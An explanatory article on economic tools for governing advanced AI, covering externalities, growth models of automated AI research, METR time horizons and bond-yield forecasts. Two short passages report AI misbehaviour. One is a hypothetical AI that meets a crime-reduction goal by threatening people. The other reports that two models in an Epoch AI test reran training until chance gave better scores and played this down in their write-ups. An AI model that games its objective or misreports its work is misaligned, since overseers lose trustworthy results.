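# Economic methods for governing and controlling advanced AI

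## Why advanced AI raises economic problems, and the tools used on them

Economists and AI researchers apply economic methods to two problems that advanced AI raises: how societies should govern its development, and how to get AI systems to do what people want. Most of this work concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The main actors are developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running models. The worst outcome in the literature is a catastrophe, either human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

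Much safety work is engineering research on how to train, test and monitor models, but whether a company uses the resulting methods depends partly on money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that the economic incentives behind that decision have received less attention than the technical methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than on chance. Amodei runs Anthropic and is an interested party, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If these choices change the risk, the economic incentives that influence them do too.

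At present, much of the financial incentive is to develop AI quickly. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI will pass 7 trillion dollars over five years, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion. Companies of that size also have a lot to lose from a disaster, and some of the optimists Mills describes expect civil or criminal liability to keep developers careful.

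### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can release it now or test it first. The test delays the release, and the delay costs the developer 10 billion dollars. Without the test, there is a 2 percent chance that the model causes harm worth 2 trillion dollars. With the test, the chance is 1 percent. (The figures are invented, to keep the sums easy.)

To compare the options, an economist computes the expected value of each by multiplying every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 500 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. An immediate release has an expected harm of 2 percent of 2 trillion dollars, or 40 billion, and a release after testing has an expected harm of 20 billion. Testing therefore reduces expected harm by 20 billion dollars, while the delay costs 10 billion.

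The developer values the test differently because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose it has assets of 500 billion dollars and the law makes it fully liable for any harm. In a 2 trillion dollar disaster, victims would go uncompensated for 1.5 trillion. The test cuts the developer's chance of losing its 500 billion by one percentage point, which is worth 5 billion dollars to it. Since the test costs 10 billion, the developer does not run it.

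| Billions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | 40 | 20 |
| Part of that harm the developer would pay for | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 10 |
| **Total cost to society** | **40** | **30** |
| **Total cost to the developer** | **10** | **15** |

Nobody in this story is malicious or misinformed. The developer believes the same probabilities as everyone else and obeys the law.

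The example leaves out customers' losses from a delayed release and the developer's own interest in fixing faults that a test may reveal. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. An analyst therefore has to try a range of figures and check whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion here is fairly sensitive to the figures used. If the test lowered the chance of disaster only from 2 to 1.6 percent, society would gain 8 billion dollars, and the delay, which costs 10 billion dollars, would no longer be worth it.

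### Costs that fall on others

The two totals in the table differ because of an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chooses it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of road vehicles. When a safety failure injures pedestrians as well as the people inside, the pedestrians' injuries are a negative externality, and the protection that a safer vehicle gives them is a positive one.

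AI has many negative externalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent, where the harm to the victim is not part of the cost of making the product. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harms that are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. Competition adds to the problem, since a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

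Economists measure how much an externality matters by comparing the market outcome, in which each party considers only its own costs and benefits, with the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's. If a factory pollutes a river where a village fishes, and a filter costs less than the lost fish are worth, the planner would install the filter but the factory, left to itself, would not. In the release example, the planner tests and the developer does not, which makes the market outcome worse by 10 billion dollars in expected value.

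The planner's choice is a benchmark for the market's, and a gap between the two is a reason to look for a policy. Real governments, however, have their own aims and know less than the planner does. Some models use a decision-maker with a narrower goal. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to a cap on the AI services that customers give up and a deadline for each new capability. Someone else has to decide how high the cap should be, which is a large part of what a full social planner would have to work out.

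A related problem is that much safety research is a public good, which people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A flood wall, for example, protects every house behind it, so each owner would prefer to let the neighbours build it, which economists call free-riding. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that AI safety research will be underfunded by default for the same reason, and suggests a joint international research project. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the idea to training data that makes models safer, since a developer that spends time collecting such data may fall behind one that does not.

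That last claim depends on what customers want, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* concedes. A firm will pay extra for an AI system that does not leak its files, so the market can supply this kind of safety as an ordinary product feature. The public-good argument is stronger for knowledge that any developer can copy, and for protection that extends to people who are not customers.

Spending figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists grants of up to 4 million pounds in total from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for projects that protect society's systems against AI-related harm. Private investment in generative AI was 33.9 billion dollars in 2024. Some pledges are larger than the UK grants, such as the OpenAI Foundation's 25 billion dollars for a group of causes that includes such protection. Showing that this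 work is underfunded would require a separate estimate of whether more spending would do enough good to justify it.

### Wealth, time and survival

Adding up dollars works well enough for assessing a delayed product, but badly when an outcome could make everyone many times richer or kill them. Economists need additional quantities for those cases.

The curvature of utility, gamma (γ), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the standard formula, the value of one more dollar to a person who consumes an amount c is proportional to 1/c^γ. If that person's consumption grows tenfold, the extra dollar is worth a tenth as much when gamma is 1 and a hundredth as much when gamma is 2. A high gamma is therefore a reason for caution about AI, because the added riches bring little extra welfare, while a person who dies still loses everything.

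The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future welfare relative to present welfare. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 37 percent as much as the same welfare today, and at 3 percent it counts for about 5 percent. The choice of rate is partly ethical. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers entering the field, explains that a rate of zero treats future welfare as mattering as much as present welfare, which can lead a person to prioritize the far future over everything else. Because extinction would remove all later generations, two analysts who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about policy if they use different discount rates.

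A third quantity, the hazard rate, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. Small rates add up over time, so a boiler with a 1 percent chance of bursting each month has an 11 percent chance of bursting within a year and a 45 percent chance within five. The hazard rate helps in analyzing delay, which has two opposing effects on risk. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also leaves people exposed to existing systems for longer.

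### Delegation

In a principal-agent relationship, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that has its own aims or information. For example, a builder may save money on the pipes because the homeowner cannot see behind the plaster. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies these relationships, including which payments and checks would make good work the builder's best choice.

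Governing AI developers and controlling AI systems are both principal-agent problems. A government that relies on a developer to assess its own models is a principal with poor information, because the developer can keep private much of what it knows about training failures and internal test results. Inside the company, the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, imagines an advanced system trained to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system could meet that goal more easily by threatening people into silence than by preventing crime. It would then be doing what its training rewarded, which was only a proxy for what people wanted. Siegmann thinks the comparison with contracts shows why the problem is hard but has so far done little to solve it.

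### Where the work came from

Siegmann, then at MIT, wrote *Economics and AI Risk* in August 2023 as a research agenda, and often found no academic literature to summarise. One of its two halves, on governance, covers the direction of technological development and how subsidies or bans could change it, competition and information-sharing between developers, the supply of inputs such as compute, and the forecasting of capabilities and risks. Siegmann hoped that forecasts could do for AI policy what estimates of the social cost of carbon had done for climate policy, but warned that AI may move faster than climate change and be harder to quantify, and that experts may disagree about it more.

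The other half, controllability, means getting AI systems to do reliably what humans want. Its economic topics include conflict between AI systems that can bind themselves to future actions, the design of prediction markets, and social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Siegmann also connects the two halves through a way to value a training process. Training may produce any of several behaviours g, each with probability p(g). S(g) is the benefit to the user, O(g) is the benefit to everyone else, and c is the cost of training. The user's expected value is the sum of p(g) × S(g), minus c, while society's is the sum of p(g) × [S(g) + O(g)], minus c. The externality O(g) can be negative even when the system does exactly what its user intended, as when it helps someone commit fraud.

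In a companion paper, *Economics and AI Risk: Background* (2023), Siegmann adds that society should choose technology and policy together, because the best choice of one may depend on the other.

Established economists took up the wider subject at about the same time. After a workshop at Asilomar in California in March 2024, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drafted an agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. It treats AI races among individual researchers, companies and countries as a familiar externality problem, because whoever gets ahead collects the reward while the danger falls on a much wider group. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), sets out nine "Grand Challenges", including safety risks, growth, income distribution and human well-being.

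A book with the same title as the draft followed on 4 September 2026, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited it from the papers of a conference at Stanford a year earlier. An NBER volume of 2019 had dealt mainly with narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks. The editors write in their introduction that this time they told contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to work out what follows. Most of the sixteen chapters are about jobs, firms, markets and knowledge. Only the last, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, is mainly about catastrophe.

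*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* notes that much of the economics of AI is labour economics, and suggests that papers on extinction may be hard to publish because economists would rather study trade-offs than all-or-nothing outcomes. Some of the newest work on catastrophe has come out as working papers, including Gan's and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models companies that must choose between speed and safety.

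Different tasks call for different branches of economics:

| Task | Economic method |
|---|---|
| Forecast the speed of AI progress | Growth models |
| Find out what investors and experts expect | Interest rates and surveys |
| Decide how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk | Cost-benefit analysis, using what people pay to avoid small risks of death |
| Weigh faster growth against extinction | Expected utility, with curvature and discounting |
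| Set the pace of development | Planner models with a hazard rate |
| Analyse races and agreements to slow down | Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others do |
| Make developers bear the cost of risks | Liability, insurance and taxes on externalities |
| Organise safety testing and access to dangerous capabilities | Market design, the writing of rules for trade |
| Give an AI system good incentives | Contract theory |
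| Get honest predictions from an AI system | Scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts, and prediction markets |
| Manage many AI agents that serve many people | Game theory and social choice |

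## Forecasting the speed of AI progress with growth models

The speed of AI progress determines how much time researchers and governments have for safety work. If the best models take five years to become a thousand times more efficient, a regulator can spend two of those years learning how to test them. If the same gain takes one year, most of it will have happened before the first test is ready.

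Economists can forecast the speed of AI progress with growth models, which they first built to explain why economies get richer over decades. The models became relevant to AI because AI systems have begun to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. In an intelligence explosion, each turn of the loop is faster than the last. The paper urges policymakers to find out how far developers have automated their research, to develop ways of steering an explosion, and to prepare for its effects. These steps are more urgent if the loop would speed up, which in growth models depends on the values of a few parameters.

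### The research equation

Most models of the loop contain some version of this equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets out of a given set of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of the same skill.
- R is research effort, the number of researchers (human or AI) at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, since some of them duplicate each other's work.
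- β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If β is 0.5 and R stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent, because researchers have used up the easier ideas.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research effort R grows at a steady rate, software A can grow steadily only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as R. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2.

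### What happens when AI does the research

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). If the returns to research exceed one (λ > β), growth speeds up as software improves. If the returns are below one, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth of the AI workforce, and progress slows.

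With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.7 and the third 3.5. All the intervals add up to 4/(1 − 0.933), or about 60 months, so the model implies infinitely many doublings within five years. With λ at 0.4, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before, and growth never becomes unbounded.

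| λ (β = 0.5) | Returns to research | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to unbounded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 56 months | never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 40 months | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 23 months | 31 months |

Real software cannot improve without limit, so the 60 months are better read as the time by which some constraint missing from the equation must have slowed progress. The column for ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, is more useful to a regulator. Its values range from under two years to almost five, and the rows differ only in a parameter that nobody has measured well.

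The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether progress speeds up, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so a forecast needs more than the ratio. Halving both, to 0.3 and 0.25, leaves the ratio at 1.2 but delays unbounded growth from 60 months to about 117.

To estimate the ratio, researchers compare how fast an area of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If effort doubled five times while the software doubled six times, the returns were roughly 1.2. Good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews the evidence, singles out a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed, and concludes that the returns may be high enough for accelerating growth on fixed hardware, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

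Another problem with the method is that researchers can estimate λ/β from a period of steady growth, but not λ and β separately, and handing research over to AI would end the steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists how to measure returns outside steady growth as an open question.

### Work that AI cannot do

The calculation assumed that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that AI does 95 percent of the work instantly and for free, and people still have to do the other 5 percent. Researchers who used to divide their time among all the tasks can now spend it on the few that remain, so they finish 20 times as many projects. Making the AI better at its own share would not increase this number. In general, if AI does a share s of the work in this way, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − s), which is 5 for a share of 80 percent and 100 for a share of 99 percent.

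This ceiling rests on the assumption that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. It is higher for a laboratory that can replace some human judgement with many cheap experiments, and lower for one that cannot move its staff to the remaining tasks.

With λ at 0.6, twenty times the research effort raises the growth rate of software only about sixfold. Once the ceiling is reached, R also stops growing with A. With β at 0.5, each later doubling then takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress slows after an initial burst. An explosion can continue only if AI keeps taking over the remaining work.

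Computing hardware, like human tasks, could be a bottleneck. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, so a laboratory with a thousand times as many ideas could still run only the experiments its hardware allows.

### Models of the whole economy

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) focuses on how bottlenecks can limit growth. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and machines take them over on a schedule that the modeller chooses. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research, but tasks left to people may hold it back. The results of such a model depend heavily on the schedule, which the paper does not try to predict.

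Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to derive the schedule of automation from compute in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In the model, larger training runs and better software let AI perform more tasks, including research tasks, and the gains attract more spending on chips. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. This estimate depended heavily on guesses about how much compute was needed to train AI that could do all the tasks, and how much less would be enough for AI that could do a fifth.

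Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built on this approach in *GATE* (2025). GATE is an integrated assessment model, the kind climate economists use to combine a physical model with an economic one. It links compute and algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, that share to economic output, and output back to investment in AI. Investment responds to conditions inside the model, and adjustment costs make sudden jumps in spending expensive. Epoch AI published GATE as an interactive sandbox where users set the parameters and policies, so any date it produces depends on a particular set of assumptions.

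These extra links can matter more than the returns to software research alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between several research sectors. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

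In the slow case from the earlier example, λ was 0.4 and β was 0.5. If the stock of hardware now grows half as fast as software, progress speeds up. The number of AI researchers depends on both hardware and software, so R grows in proportion to A^1.5, and R^λ in proportion to A^0.6. This outweighs the A^(−0.5) from ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling again takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Returns of 0.8 were too low for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, but they are high enough when hardware grows at this rate.

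Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In the simulation, growth becomes unbounded within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are much less convinced that it will. They rely on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is a weak link, meaning that too little of it limits total output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter still serves few meals. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

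Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and at that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 2 percent. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth. The gain from cognitive work depends heavily on σ. It is 50 percent at a σ of 0.5, and at 0.75 output more than triples. If 95 percent of tasks became infinitely productive, output would rise to only 3.6 times its original level at a σ of 0.3, compared with 20 times at 0.5.

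Their forecasts also need an estimate of how quickly machines take over tasks. They base it on American industry data and on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool about which tasks were automated and when. They call this their "heroic measurement". For private business, it implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

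Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward twice. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. In the slower run, the results look almost the same for 75 years whether AI can eventually do every task or 3 percent stay human forever. Early growth figures would thus be a poor guide to whether AI will eventually be able to do every task.

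*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to such weak links. The models differ less than their dates suggest, since both groups produce an explosion when AI takes over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from decades of experience with tractors, industrial robots and computers, whereas Davidson and colleagues infer it from recent AI. Even the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two runs would be too slow if AI learned most research tasks within a few years.

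Governments may have little time to prepare even if economic growth is slow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering adds little to output, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. For safety policy, the speed of AI research is usually a better guide than GDP growth.

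### Evidence from late 2026

The most widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. METR published its latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year in roughly 20 months, or 5.6 doublings.

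Reanalyses support the growth rate of METR's time horizons more than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, such an error would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the early rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the later rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the recent part of the trend is a safer basis for forecasts.

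A bigger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the horizons in internal use would lag the extrapolation by about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

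METR's own update supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR also asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a complete research project. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

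Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups played this down or left it out. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult, as well as finding a new one. This is only one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The misleading write-ups matter for the growth models because people have to check AI's results. If checking takes a tenth of researchers' time and they cannot delegate it, the speed-up is at most tenfold.

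In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

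A doubled pace is compatible with Epoch AI's results, because AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. With λ at 0.6, research effort has to rise to 3.2 times its current level to double the growth rate. Under the fixed-proportions rule, AI would have to do a little over two thirds of the work without taking up researchers' time. The other third could be the tasks that the models did badly in the tests, such as choosing ideas and reporting results honestly.

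Inferring an explosion from a doubled pace is harder. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he did before. On the second, a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute rules out the view that a shortage of chips would cancel almost all the benefit of extra labour. It does not rule out a shortage that takes effect later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. The third step looks only slightly stronger. He concludes that AI will probably take over AI research sooner than he had expected, but that an explosion afterwards "still could go either way".

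Cotra's extrapolation assumes that all three steps hold, so it is better treated as the fast end of a range. Even at the slow end, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. A government that plans for the recent pace to continue is therefore being optimistic about how much time it has.

Time horizons cannot settle the question, because chips and software improved and spending grew at the same time during the period METR measured. Estimating the returns to research requires separate records of the effort and compute that went into software and of how much the software improved. Developers have such records, but METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers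 go faster.

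## Reading forecasts from interest rates and surveys

Growth models turn assumptions about AI research into forecast dates. Forecasters can also infer what other people believe from financial market prices, or ask them directly in surveys. Market prices are useful because investors lose money when they are wrong.

### The argument from saving

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a market expecting transformative AI would have high real interest rates, meaning interest after subtracting inflation. Their reasoning has four premises:

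- Someone who expects to be much richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them by then.
- Someone who expects to be dead in 2040 has no reason to save for it either.
- When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend.
- Investors know about AI and trade on what they know, so rates reflect the best available forecast.

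The first three premises lead to a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, here with the risk of extinction written separately:

real interest rate = discount rate + yearly extinction hazard + γ × expected growth

With a discount rate of 1 percent, a gamma of 1 and expected growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If people expect growth of 10 percent instead, the rate is 11 percent. A 2 percent yearly risk of extinction adds 2 percentage points in either case. Chow and colleagues define transformative growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would put the rate above 31 percent.

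In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The formula treats growth as certain. When investors are unsure, a bond's price is an average over the outcomes they consider possible, and the ordinary outcomes dominate because that is where the bond's payment is worth most. A modest chance of transformative AI therefore has a small effect on the yield, the yearly return that a bond's buyer earns by holding it to the end:

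| What investors expect over ten years (discount rate 1 percent, γ = 1) | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 2 percent growth throughout | 3.0 percent |
| 2 percent growth for five years, then 10 percent | 7.0 percent |
| A 10 percent chance of that boom, otherwise 2 percent growth | 3.3 percent |
| A 10 percent chance of extinction within the ten years, otherwise 2 percent growth | 4.1 percent |

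Low interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect a boom soon, but they do little to rule out a one-in-ten chance of one. High rates would also be ambiguous, because investors would push them up whether they hoped to become rich or feared extinction.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits from a successful AI, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

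### Do growth expectations move rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with surveys covering 89 countries, in which professional forecasters predict growth and inflation ten years ahead. Where possible, they took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rates on these bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Regressions on changes over time gave an average of 0.53 points. That corresponds to a gamma of about one half, which means 10 percent growth would imply a real rate of about 6 percent instead of 11.

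Expected growth and interest rates are related, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also left out survey rounds in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point, so applying the result to an AI boom extrapolates far beyond their data. They rely on other research for the premise that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, for example, families saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

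*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether US government bond yields change around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and again with 30 days on each side. It then repeats the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to estimate how often chance alone would produce such results.

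Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time in the shorter window and 13 percent in the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner afterwards. The fall was clearer around the 17 releases where they did, with random dates giving a result as extreme 0.7 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent in the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

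This is the opposite of what the formula predicts for good news about AI. If the formula is taken literally, with a gamma of 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these figures add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show what they expect from it.

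### Who gets the gains

One explanation for the fall is that AI may not enrich the people whose saving sets bond prices. Suppose AI doubles the income of shareholders and threatens the wages of everyone else. Average income rises, but worried workers save more and accept a lower return on safe bonds. In a model of this kind in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

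Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. A household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. The two models differ mainly in how people get a share of the gains from AI, and nobody knows yet how that will work.

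Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would make US government bonds safer by helping the government pay its debts. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that stay on the developer's computers but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the two groups of releases could also explain the result.

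Chow and colleagues list two ways the first premise can fail even if everyone shares in the gains. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, a boom that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. And if AI creates desirable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar may stay valuable to the rich. Neither exception affects the premise about extinction.

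### Can an investor profit from being right?

Prices reflect good information only if people who have it can make money from it. An investor who thinks the market underestimates AI can bet against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 3 to 4 percent, its price falls by 26 percent and the investor profits.

The difficulty is that the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, and keeping it open costs money until then. If they change their minds just before AI makes everyone rich, the investor collects the profit when it is worth least. After human extinction there is no profit at all. A correct forecast is therefore nearly useless to a trader if other investors will ignore it for fifteen years. This makes Chow and colleagues' second conclusion, that markets are wrong, easier to believe for distant events than for AI that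 most investors will recognise within a year or two.

### Real rates in late 2026

The yield on ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Real borrowing costs have also risen outside the US. Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies.

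If AI caused the whole increase of 1.3 points, the formula with a gamma of 1 implies that investors could have come to see either a 12 percent chance of extinction within ten years or a 37 percent chance of a boom with 10 percent growth in the last five of those years. But AI may not be the cause. Even if it is, the increase may come from current borrowing by developers and data-centre companies rather than from investors' beliefs about 2036.

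In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Brooks compares saving and investment across the American economy and blames the government's budget deficit for higher yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks argues that if AI had been pushing yields up, they should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in November, but they barely moved. However, this test covers only one week, and investors may have lowered their hopes for AI companies' profits without changing their view of the economy.

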